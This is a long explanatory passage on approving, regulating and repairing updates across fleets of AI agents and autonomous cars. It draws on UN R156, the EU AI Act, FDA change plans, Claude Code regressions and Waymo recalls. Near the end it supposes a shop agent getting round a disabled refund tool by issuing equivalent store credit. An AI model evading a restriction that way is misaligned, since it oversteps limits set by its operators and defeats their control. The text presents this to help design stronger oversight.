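Requiring two people to approve each change protects against both misuse and stolen accounts. Suppose 50 employees can each push a change alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of abusing this power or losing control of the account. The company then has about a 4.9% chance per year of an unauthorised change. If every change needs approval from two of these people, at least two of them must abuse their power or lose control of their accounts, and the chance falls to about 0.12%. The real risk is probably higher, because one attack can capture several accounts and a busy reviewer may approve changes without reading them.

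The software that installs updates has to enforce this rule. The author and the reviewer can each approve the same hash of the new prompt. A separate signing service then adds the company's signature only if it finds both approvals, and copies reject any prompt without that signature. Neither employee holds the signing key. Uptane's two repositories divide authority over car updates for the same reason. Changes to the signing service also need two approvals, because otherwise one administrator could switch the rule off.

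Some changes need more approval than others. The online shop might use these rules:

| Change to the agent | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent, or return to the last approved release | Any engineer on duty |
| Correct a sentence in the system prompt | The author and a reviewer |
| Raise the refund limit from €200 to €500 | The author, a reviewer and the finance team |
| Replace the model | The author, a reviewer and the person responsible for the full set of tests |

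One engineer can stop the agent at night without a colleague's approval, because waiting for it would let the harm continue. Knight Capital had no clear rule like this in 2012.

Each change also needs an entry in a log that the author of the change can't edit. The entry should list the old and new hashes, the author, the reviewers, the time and the reason. After agents running release 42 told customers they had 90 days to return an order, such a log would show who approved the new prompt and which sentences they reviewed. Changes to settings belong in the same log, since raising a refund limit can cost more than a bug in the code.

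### When the law requires a new approval

Regulators can't review every update to every product, so each regime has to define which changes matter.

| Rules | Who assesses the product before its first sale | When does a later change need new approval? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, vehicles | An approval authority | When it affects what the authority approved |
| US vehicle safety law | The maker | Never, though the maker must report safety defects |
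| Chinese vehicle rules | The industry ministry | When it changes approved technical parameters or more advanced automated driving |
| US medical device law | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for many devices | When it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider | When it is a "substantial modification" |

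#### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force on 22 January 2021, and the EU has required all new cars to comply since July 2024. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, known as its software update management system. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. During that period, the maker assesses each update itself and requests an extension of the vehicle's approval if the update affects it. itemis' *UNECE R156* notes that this also applies to updates installed by cable in a workshop.

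The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers. The first part of the number refers to that regulation, and the second identifies the maker's steering software. An update that makes a car correct its course more sharply would probably need an extension of the approval and a new number. One that only changes the map's colours would not, so two cars with the same steering number can still have different software elsewhere.

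Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, distinguished the law on approving a type of vehicle from the national law on registering individual cars. Even if an authority approves new software for the type, a country's registration law also has to allow it on cars that people already own. Zastrow called on governments to harmonise these laws.

#### Recalls and filings

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can install an update without government approval. Their main duty is to report any safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that it exists, even if an over-the-air update has already fixed it. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent cars an update to help Autopilot recognise emergency vehicles.

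This allows quick repairs, such as Waymo's for its school-bus fault, but it also means no outsider checks an update before drivers receive it. NHTSA learned of the faulty Jeep update only after cars had lost power on the road.

China requires carmakers to do more before they release an update. Under rules from 2022 that regulators tightened in February 2025, a carmaker must file updates with the industry ministry before sending them to cars. If an update changes technical parameters that the ministry approved, the carmaker must first get the approval changed. The ministry must also approve updates to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself in some conditions without constant supervision. If an update repairs a safety defect, the carmaker must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. A change to how a driverless taxi reacts to a stopped bus could go out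 the same day in the United States but have to wait for permission in China.

#### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a provider to check a high-risk AI system against the Act's requirements before selling or using it. The provider must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

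Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use of an agent. If the provider described monthly retraining in the first assessment and set limits on how the agent's performance could change, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. This rule is explicit in the Act for systems that continue to learn after their release. If the provider then makes an unplanned change by letting the agent judge applicants by their social media posts, the agent probably needs a new assessment. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. For example, a company that bought an agent to answer questions about holidays and starts using it to rank applicants has to meet the Act's requirements itself.

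For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment without an outside body. A "new assessment" can therefore mean that the company that wants to release a change also approves it, though authorities can inspect the records later.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. On that timetable, providers do not yet have to repeat assessments as of December 2026. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

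Most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid an assessment by leaving an old version in place, which gives it a reason to prolong version skew. Vehicles are largely outside these duties because they have their own approval laws.

### Approving future changes to medical devices

The FDA normally requires a new submission if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a device that changes every few years, but a maker of AI software may want to retrain its model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get such changes approved in advance. The FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled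 Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that device makers describe the planned changes, write a protocol for carrying them out and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can install any change listed in the plan without another submission, as long as the maker has followed the protocol.

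Planned changes must be specific, be few enough to test, and keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. If a version fails its tests because of the planned change, the maker must record the failure and not install that version. Breaking the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can then seize it or go to court, according to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024).

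The FDA also asks makers how they will track harmful events for each update, how users will see which version produced a result, and whether they have criteria for rolling an update back. It distinguishes global changes, which go to every device, from local adaptations, which differ between hospitals or patients. For local adaptations, the plan has to state which conditions justify a difference.

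#### A global change: fewer false alarms

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original device detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new version's detection rate must then be above 93%.

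| Emergencies in the test | Detected by the new version | Confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 378 (94.5%) | 92.3–96.7% | Not enough evidence |
| 2,000 | 1,890 (94.5%) | 93.5–95.5% | Within the limit |

The measured rate is the same in both tests, but only the larger test rules out a loss of more than two points. If the new version also has significantly fewer false alarms, the maker can update the instructions, inform users and install the new version on every device without a new submission.

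In a variation on this example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker can't advertise this ability without a separate submission, even though it might help patients.

#### A local adaptation: ventilator settings

In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings and a clinician enters them. The maker had too little data on patients with a certain condition when it first sold the software. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model for these patients at particular sites, so that the recommended air volumes vary less.

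Suppose 40 hospitals use the software, and six have treated enough of these patients. The maker retrains a model for each of the six, checks it against patient outcomes and harmful events as the protocol specifies, and installs it only at that hospital. The other 34 keep the common version. The fleet now has seven versions, all of them current. A version record has to include the site, because updating every hospital to the newest model would give some of them the wrong one.

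Local changes also create more chances for error. If a test passes 5% of unsafe models and all six new models are unsafe, there is a 26% chance that at least one will pass.

The maker also has to follow the protocol exactly. In the FDA's example, a maker can't use the planned reference standard (the method for determining the right answer) and substitutes another, so it needs a new submission. This applies even if the retrained model is excellent, because the FDA agreed to a particular way of showing that.

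### Could a plan cover an agent that learns in use?

The guidance already covers "continuous learning", in which software automatically changes its own model. The FDA says it will consider plans for such devices and suggests setting clear boundaries on what can change. Supporters argue that regulators needn't know what a system will learn if they have approved the tests every change must pass. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares a plan to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

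Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, also argues that monitoring after release provides better evidence than a long study before it. A study tests one version months before launch, while monitoring can detect problems nobody predicted. The consultancy would profit from such work, but its argument fits what is known about agents, because a test on a fresh copy can miss failures that appear only after months of use.

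The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for views on how to regulate devices that use models like those behind chatbots. It also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options include repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and watching for a decline in performance.

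Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, gives reasons for doubt. Under current quality rules, a maker must retest a device after a design change, but a learning system can drift without any single change to trigger the test. Lenz also points out that the paper does not explain how makers should set pass marks for a device whose answers vary. The FDA has previously offered to accept more evidence after release, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

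An agent with its own memory is also a poor fit for a plan that lists specific changes in advance. The maker of the alarm software knows it will retrain one model to reduce false alarms, but nobody could have listed the refund habit that Shao and colleagues' simulated agent picked up from one good rating.

Testing every copy nightly would not fully solve this. A harmful note that an agent writes at 10:00 can influence its work for 14 hours before a test at midnight. If 1,000 copies each have their own memory and the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten healthy copies would fail each night, and staff would have to investigate them.

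A more workable plan would separate learning from use. The agent could propose notes during the day but act on them only after they had passed the approved tests, much as LinkedIn does with its support agent's files. This turns continuous learning into a series of updates that a plan can describe. However, the agent can't use this morning's lesson this afternoon, which may be the main reason for having it learn. A plan therefore seems realistic for an agent that adjusts a few thresholds or adopts tested notes once a week, but much harder to devise for one that writes its own tools and uses them immediately.

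A device maker may also not control the model in its device. The discussion paper treats a supplier's update to the model as a separate source of change, and asks how device makers should detect and evaluate it. Possible responses range from documenting the change internally to getting FDA authorisation first. If a supplier gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model and the review of its replacement takes 90, the device has no approved model for 30 days. Under one proposal, suppliers could file confidential information with the FDA, including commitments to announce updates, and device makers could refer to it.

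The paper isn't guidance and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments gave widely differing advice, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Does an updated agent keep its certificate and its contracts?

A certificate tied to the exact hash of a release is easy to check, but even a one-line security patch makes it invalid. An agent with two releases a day would need 14 new certificates a week. If a certificate instead covered only the company's update procedures, the agent could change completely and remain certified, as long as the company completed the required paperwork. UN Regulation 156 and the FDA's plans fall between these two approaches, because approval remains valid after changes within set limits.

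There is no settled rule for an agent whose memory changes while its release stays the same. An auditor may have certified a fresh copy, while a customer uses one with a year of notes. The certificate still matches the release but may no longer describe the agent's behaviour. A certificate could state the largest memory the auditor tested, or expire after a fixed period of use.

An update doesn't usually end a company's contractual duties, because the company made the contract and the agent only acted for it. If an agent running release 42 promised customers 90 days to return an order, installing release 43 doesn't cancel the promise, though the shop might argue that it was never binding. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

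Deciding who must approve an update would be harder if agents could hold duties themselves. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes treating agents as legally identifiable business entities bound by contracts. A court would then have to decide whether an agent with new weights, a new prompt and an empty memory was still the same party. If the duties belonged to a single release, an owner could escape a bad contract by installing an update. Attaching the duties to a lasting identity would prevent this, but the new release might lack the tools or permissions to fulfil the old one's contracts.

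Business customers can settle part of this in advance. A bank that accepted release 41 after three weeks of tests has no particular reason to trust release 42. Its contract can specify which changes require notice, which require the bank's consent, and how long the provider will keep the old release available while the bank tests the new one.

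## Finding, containing and fixing a fault across a mixed fleet

An update can pass its tests, get every approval it needs and still be faulty. The operator then has to find and repair the fault while copies of the agent keep working, often on several versions. Most of this work falls into six steps.

| Step | What the operator does | How version skew gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that some copies behave badly | A fault in a few copies barely changes the fleet's average |
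| Find the affected versions | Works out which copies have the fault | Several faults can overlap, each in different copies |
| Contain | Limits the harm until a repair is ready | Every version in use has to understand the order to stop or hold back |
| Repair | Installs a corrected version or goes back to an old one | Copies still waiting for the repair keep the fault |
| Verify | Checks that the fault has gone | A new incident may come from a copy without the repair |
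| Report | Tells customers or a regulator what happened | A statement about "the agent" may be true of only some copies |

Version skew can also help with diagnosis, because the operator can compare old and new copies on the same day, as in a canary test.

### Three faults behind one complaint

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It traced them to the three faulty changes it made that spring, which overlapped in time and affected different sessions.

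| Change | Installed | Reversed or fixed | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limit on the length of answers in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

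Two people at the same company could have had very different experiences if one kept the default effort and returned to old sessions after lunch, while the other chose high effort and always started a new session.

| Dates | Default effort, returns to old sessions | High effort, always starts new sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning | Normal |
| 26 March–6 April | Less reasoning, and the agent forgets why it did things | Normal |
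| 7–9 April | The agent forgets | Normal |
| 10–15 April | Normal, once the program has updated | Normal |
| 16–20 April | Worse code | Worse code |

The first person would have complained for five weeks, while the second had no reason to complain until mid-April. The symptoms varied too. Some users found the agent less intelligent, others found it forgetful or noticed odd tool choices, and some reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the clearing bug also caused this last problem, because the servers couldn't reuse stored computations after the program had removed part of the conversation.

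Together, the complaints looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. When the company restored the higher default effort on 7 April, users affected by the clearing bug still had a forgetful agent, so anyone watching only the total number of complaints might have concluded that the default effort had never been a problem.

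#### Why Anthropic's own staff missed the clearing bug

Many Anthropic employees used a build of Claude Code for testing new features rather than the public build. An internal experiment on how the servers queue messages made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public build.

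The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, a condition few automated tests would include. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards they had two models review the faulty code along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

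Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. Some still need to use the test build so that customers aren't the first to try each new feature. Comparing the two groups can help trace a fault. If customers report a problem that only staff on the public build can reproduce, the difference between the builds is a good place to look for the cause.

#### Comparing sessions by version and date

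The clearing bug would have been much easier to detect among only the sessions that had been idle for over an hour. If Claude Code normally completes 80% of tasks, and the bug lowers this to 60% in the 5% of sessions it affects, the overall success rate falls only from 80% to 79%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate, engineers would need about 25,600 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. If they compared only the idle sessions, they would need about 80 from each period.

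The dates would then narrow down the cause. A decline that began on 26 March, only in sessions with a long pause, points to a change the company made that day to how the program handles pauses. A decline on 4 March that affected only users who hadn't chosen their own effort level points to the default effort level.

None of the three changes affected customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, so their results provided another comparison. If a task failed in Claude Code but succeeded through the API, the fault was probably not in the model.

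Engineers don't know beforehand which groups to compare, and trying many of them produces false leads, so they should check any promising result on new sessions. They can also compare sessions only by what the logs record. Two sessions could have the same model, effort level and program version, and differ only in whether the user had taken a long break, which the logs might not show.

The change to the system prompt was harder to find this way for Opus 4.7 because Anthropic released the model and the new prompt on the same day, so customers had never used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with the old prompt. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found the problem by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests. It now plans to run such tests for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to release changes more gradually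 if they might make the agent less capable.

### Restricting the fleet while the repair is under way

Anthropic could reverse its three changes soon after finding them, but some fixes take weeks. Several times, Waymo has kept its robotaxis away from places they couldn't handle while its engineers worked on the software.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo changed its weather controls and the cars' maps the same day to keep 3,791 cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told the company to describe that repair in an amended report.

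The restriction covered two generations of Waymo's driving system, although each might need its own software repair. It also affected the version record, because the recall covers cars as they were before the "operational changes" of 20 April. A car could therefore leave the faulty group without any change to its driving software.

#### Freeway construction zones

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones planned in advance. The company limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding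 other hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It couldn't simply return to an earlier release, because the recall covers software going back to March 2022. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so remote staff could help more if a car entered a zone anyway.

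The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the new software. During those four days, it had to know each car's software version to keep unrepaired cars off the freeway.

The repair didn't end the problem. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

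California's order didn't apply in other states, where cars with the same software could legally have stayed on the freeway. Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway driving everywhere it had allowed it, which was five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was sensible because cars running the same software share its faults, whichever state they are in. If Waymo had stopped freeway driving only in California, an identical car in Phoenix might still have driven into a closed lane.

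Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

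The June repair may never have covered the kind of closure the cars met in November, or a later release may have brought the fault back. Engineers can tell which happened by running November's sensor data through the June software in a simulator. If the June version also enters the closed lane, the repair was incomplete. If it stays out, a later change is the more likely cause, and they can test the releases in between to find the first one that fails.

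#### Orders that every version can follow

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can now mark off an area electronically and have a company direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that breaks this rule can have its permit suspended or restricted.

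Two minutes is too short to install new software, so the software already in each car has to be able to read the order. If a company changes the format of its area maps in release 50, a car still on release 48 may ignore the order and drive towards a fire. An operator should test its commands for stopping and restricting copies on the oldest version still in use, and check that each copy has confirmed the order.

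### The school-bus repair

Waymo's school-bus fault shows how long a repair can take even when the operator owns every car. The dates come mainly from what the company told NHTSA.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo produces the release in which the fault first appears |
| Mid-September | The release is in use across much of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on too early |
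| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a repair |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it in 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | The company decides to file a recall |

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble of this kind until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road. As with CrowdStrike's file, a change exposed a weakness in older code. The repair gives staying stopped priority over clearing the road.

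Waymo's own monitoring found the first case about a week after the release had spread widely. The repair reached the first car 44 days after that discovery and the last car after 56 days. Going back to the release before 20 August might have been faster, but it would have removed all the other improvements made since then.

In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA asked whether the company would do so, whether it had a repair, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service around schools and said its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. A restriction would have suspended service for a few hours each school day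 and, like the later limits on freeway driving, would have prevented most of the harm even if the engineers had misunderstood the cause.

#### Incidents during the rollout

Austin's schools reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet, so those incidents may not show that the fix failed.

The two-week rollout also gave Waymo a good chance to test the repair, because cars with and without it were driving in the same cities on the same school days. If the old version wrongly drove on in 1% of encounters with a stopped bus and the new one did so in 0.1%, about 1,060 encounters with each version would give Waymo an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After the rollout, Waymo could only compare the two versions across different weeks.

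Even a clear improvement wouldn't have proved the diagnosis right, because the same release included other changes to how cars behave around school buses, and one of those could have caused it.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November. If Waymo's records are correct, every car had the repair by then, so version skew can't explain those incidents.

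### Why most reported violations came after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a repair was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of violations is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

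#### More time and more driving

The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks of school before the repair, from mid-September to 17 November 2025. About 35 more weeks of school passed between the repair and the opening of the query. The table shows what share of the violations would occur after the repair if it reduced the rate per mile by different amounts.

| Reduction in the rate per mile | Share after the repair, with the same weekly mileage | Share after the repair, with twice the weekly mileage |
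|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 75% | 49% | 66% |
| 90% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the violations could therefore have happened after the repair even if it prevented almost three quarters of those that would otherwise have occurred, or up to 87% if weekly mileage doubled. Waymo's fleet grew by about a quarter in the six months between the school-bus recall and the freeway recall. The calculation assumes that all the earlier violations fell within those nine weeks and that people reported the same share of violations throughout.

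Extra driving can explain why there were many violations after the repair, but if the August release had been the only cause and the repair had removed it completely, there would have been none at any mileage.

#### Better reporting

People probably looked harder for violations after the first investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged from that mileage that similar earlier incidents were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Some incidents from September may therefore never have reached the regulator, while schools and journalists were watching closely by December.

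Austin's figures are less open to this problem because cameras on the buses record the violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 19 violations by 24 November and 23 by late January. That is 19 in roughly 14 weeks of school, then four in roughly seven weeks, when the earlier pace would have produced nine or ten. The repair may well have helped, but the numbers are small enough that chance could account for much of the decline.

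#### A second cause

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one violation that unfolded differently. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

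The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

The November repair was meant to prevent cars from driving on in order to get out of the way. Here the car waited and asked for help, so the repaired part of the software may have worked as intended. The car went wrong because it relied on a person's mistaken answer. Comparing software versions would not have revealed this cause, since the human agent's instructions and screen view aren't part of the car's release. A version record for a system that can ask people for help should include both.

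We can't tell from one incident how many of the others involved remote staff, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Some violations may also have happened before the August release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The release can't have caused any that took place before 20 August.

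#### A wrong diagnosis

Waymo's diagnosis seems more likely to have been incomplete than entirely wrong, meaning that the company repaired one real cause of the violations and left at least one other. If its engineers had been wrong about the August release altogether, the violations should have continued at about the same rate per encounter with a bus. The slower pace in Austin is weak evidence against that. Koopman also concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

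Waymo has reported no citations since March 2026, and later changes may have fixed the remaining causes. But schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act on it. Waymo's own data is much better, because its cars record their encounters with school buses.

#### How to tell whether a repair worked

An operator can start by running the recorded incidents through the repaired software, but a repair can pass all of them and still fail in slightly different cases. The operator can then measure how often the fault occurs in each version per opportunity, such as each encounter with a stopped school bus. Incident counts alone are misleading because they rise as the fleet grows and fall during school holidays, when fewer school buses are running, even if the fault rate hasn't changed.

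The operator then needs to explain each incident after the repair separately. If a repaired car drives on because its software classifies it as being in the way, the repair has failed and the operator should reopen the case, even if the overall incident rate has fallen by 90%. If a remote worker gave the wrong answer, the repair may be sound, but the operator has a second fault to fix.

The operator should also decide beforehand what counts as a successful fix. Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, because people often pass school buses illegally, as five apparently did on 12 January, but a car can do better than human drivers and still have the fault. The law requires every driver to stop, and a parent whose child is crossing the road can reasonably expect a repaired car to stay stopped.

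### What a report should say about versions

NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions in December 2025, while the company was preparing its school-bus recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a useful model for anyone who has to report a fault in a mixed fleet. Among other things, it asks for:

- the version each car had when it first drove on public roads;
- the version each car had at the time of each incident, in enough detail to show software and hardware updates;
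- every relevant change since March 2020, with the versions before and after it, the date and the cars that received it;
- whether Waymo withdrew the old version, and when;
- whether the changed part is interchangeable with earlier versions;
- relevant changes that Waymo might make within the next 120 days;
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

Investigators can use the versions and the numbers of encounters to calculate a rate for each version. Asking whether the old version is still running can reveal copies an operator has forgotten, like Knight Capital's eighth server. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

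The recall report that Waymo filed a week later has much less detail. It lists the software that had the fault but not the version running at each incident, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the repair worked.

Reports also need dates, because they can be amended. Waymo first reported its freeway fault in June 2026, and on 2 July it filed an amended report which added that the rollout had finished. Someone who read only the June report would not know that every car had the new software.

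Anthropic's account of Claude Code meets part of this standard voluntarily. It gives the dates, the models and the program versions that contained the last two repairs, so customers can tell which of their sessions to review. A company that had left the agent working on important code in early April, with long pauses between instructions, would have reason to review that code. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions that each change affected, so outsiders can't tell which one did the most harm.

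#### Withdrawing an AI model in part

A report should also describe any restriction still in force. Waymo took its cars off freeways but kept carrying passengers on city streets. A provider can also withdraw an AI model in part, by blocking one faulty release, switching off one tool, refusing one kind of task or limiting the model to certain customers.

Each option works only if the operator can recognise the affected copies or requests during use. Waymo knows where its cars are, so it can keep them off a freeway. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in June 2026, so it had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. A provider can refuse requests from an outdated agent program only if the program reliably reports its version. It can't restrict a model that people run on their own computers.

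An agent may also get around a partial restriction without intending to break a rule. If the online shop switches off its agent's refund tool, the agent might give an unhappy customer store credit of the same value. The operator therefore has to restrict the outcome it wants to prevent, such as giving away more than €20 without approval, across all the agent's tools.

For a partial withdrawal, the report should list which releases and uses remain available, which customers have lost access, and what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. It should also state whether each copy has confirmed the new limits, because a copy that was offline when the provider sent them may still have its old permissions when it reconnects.
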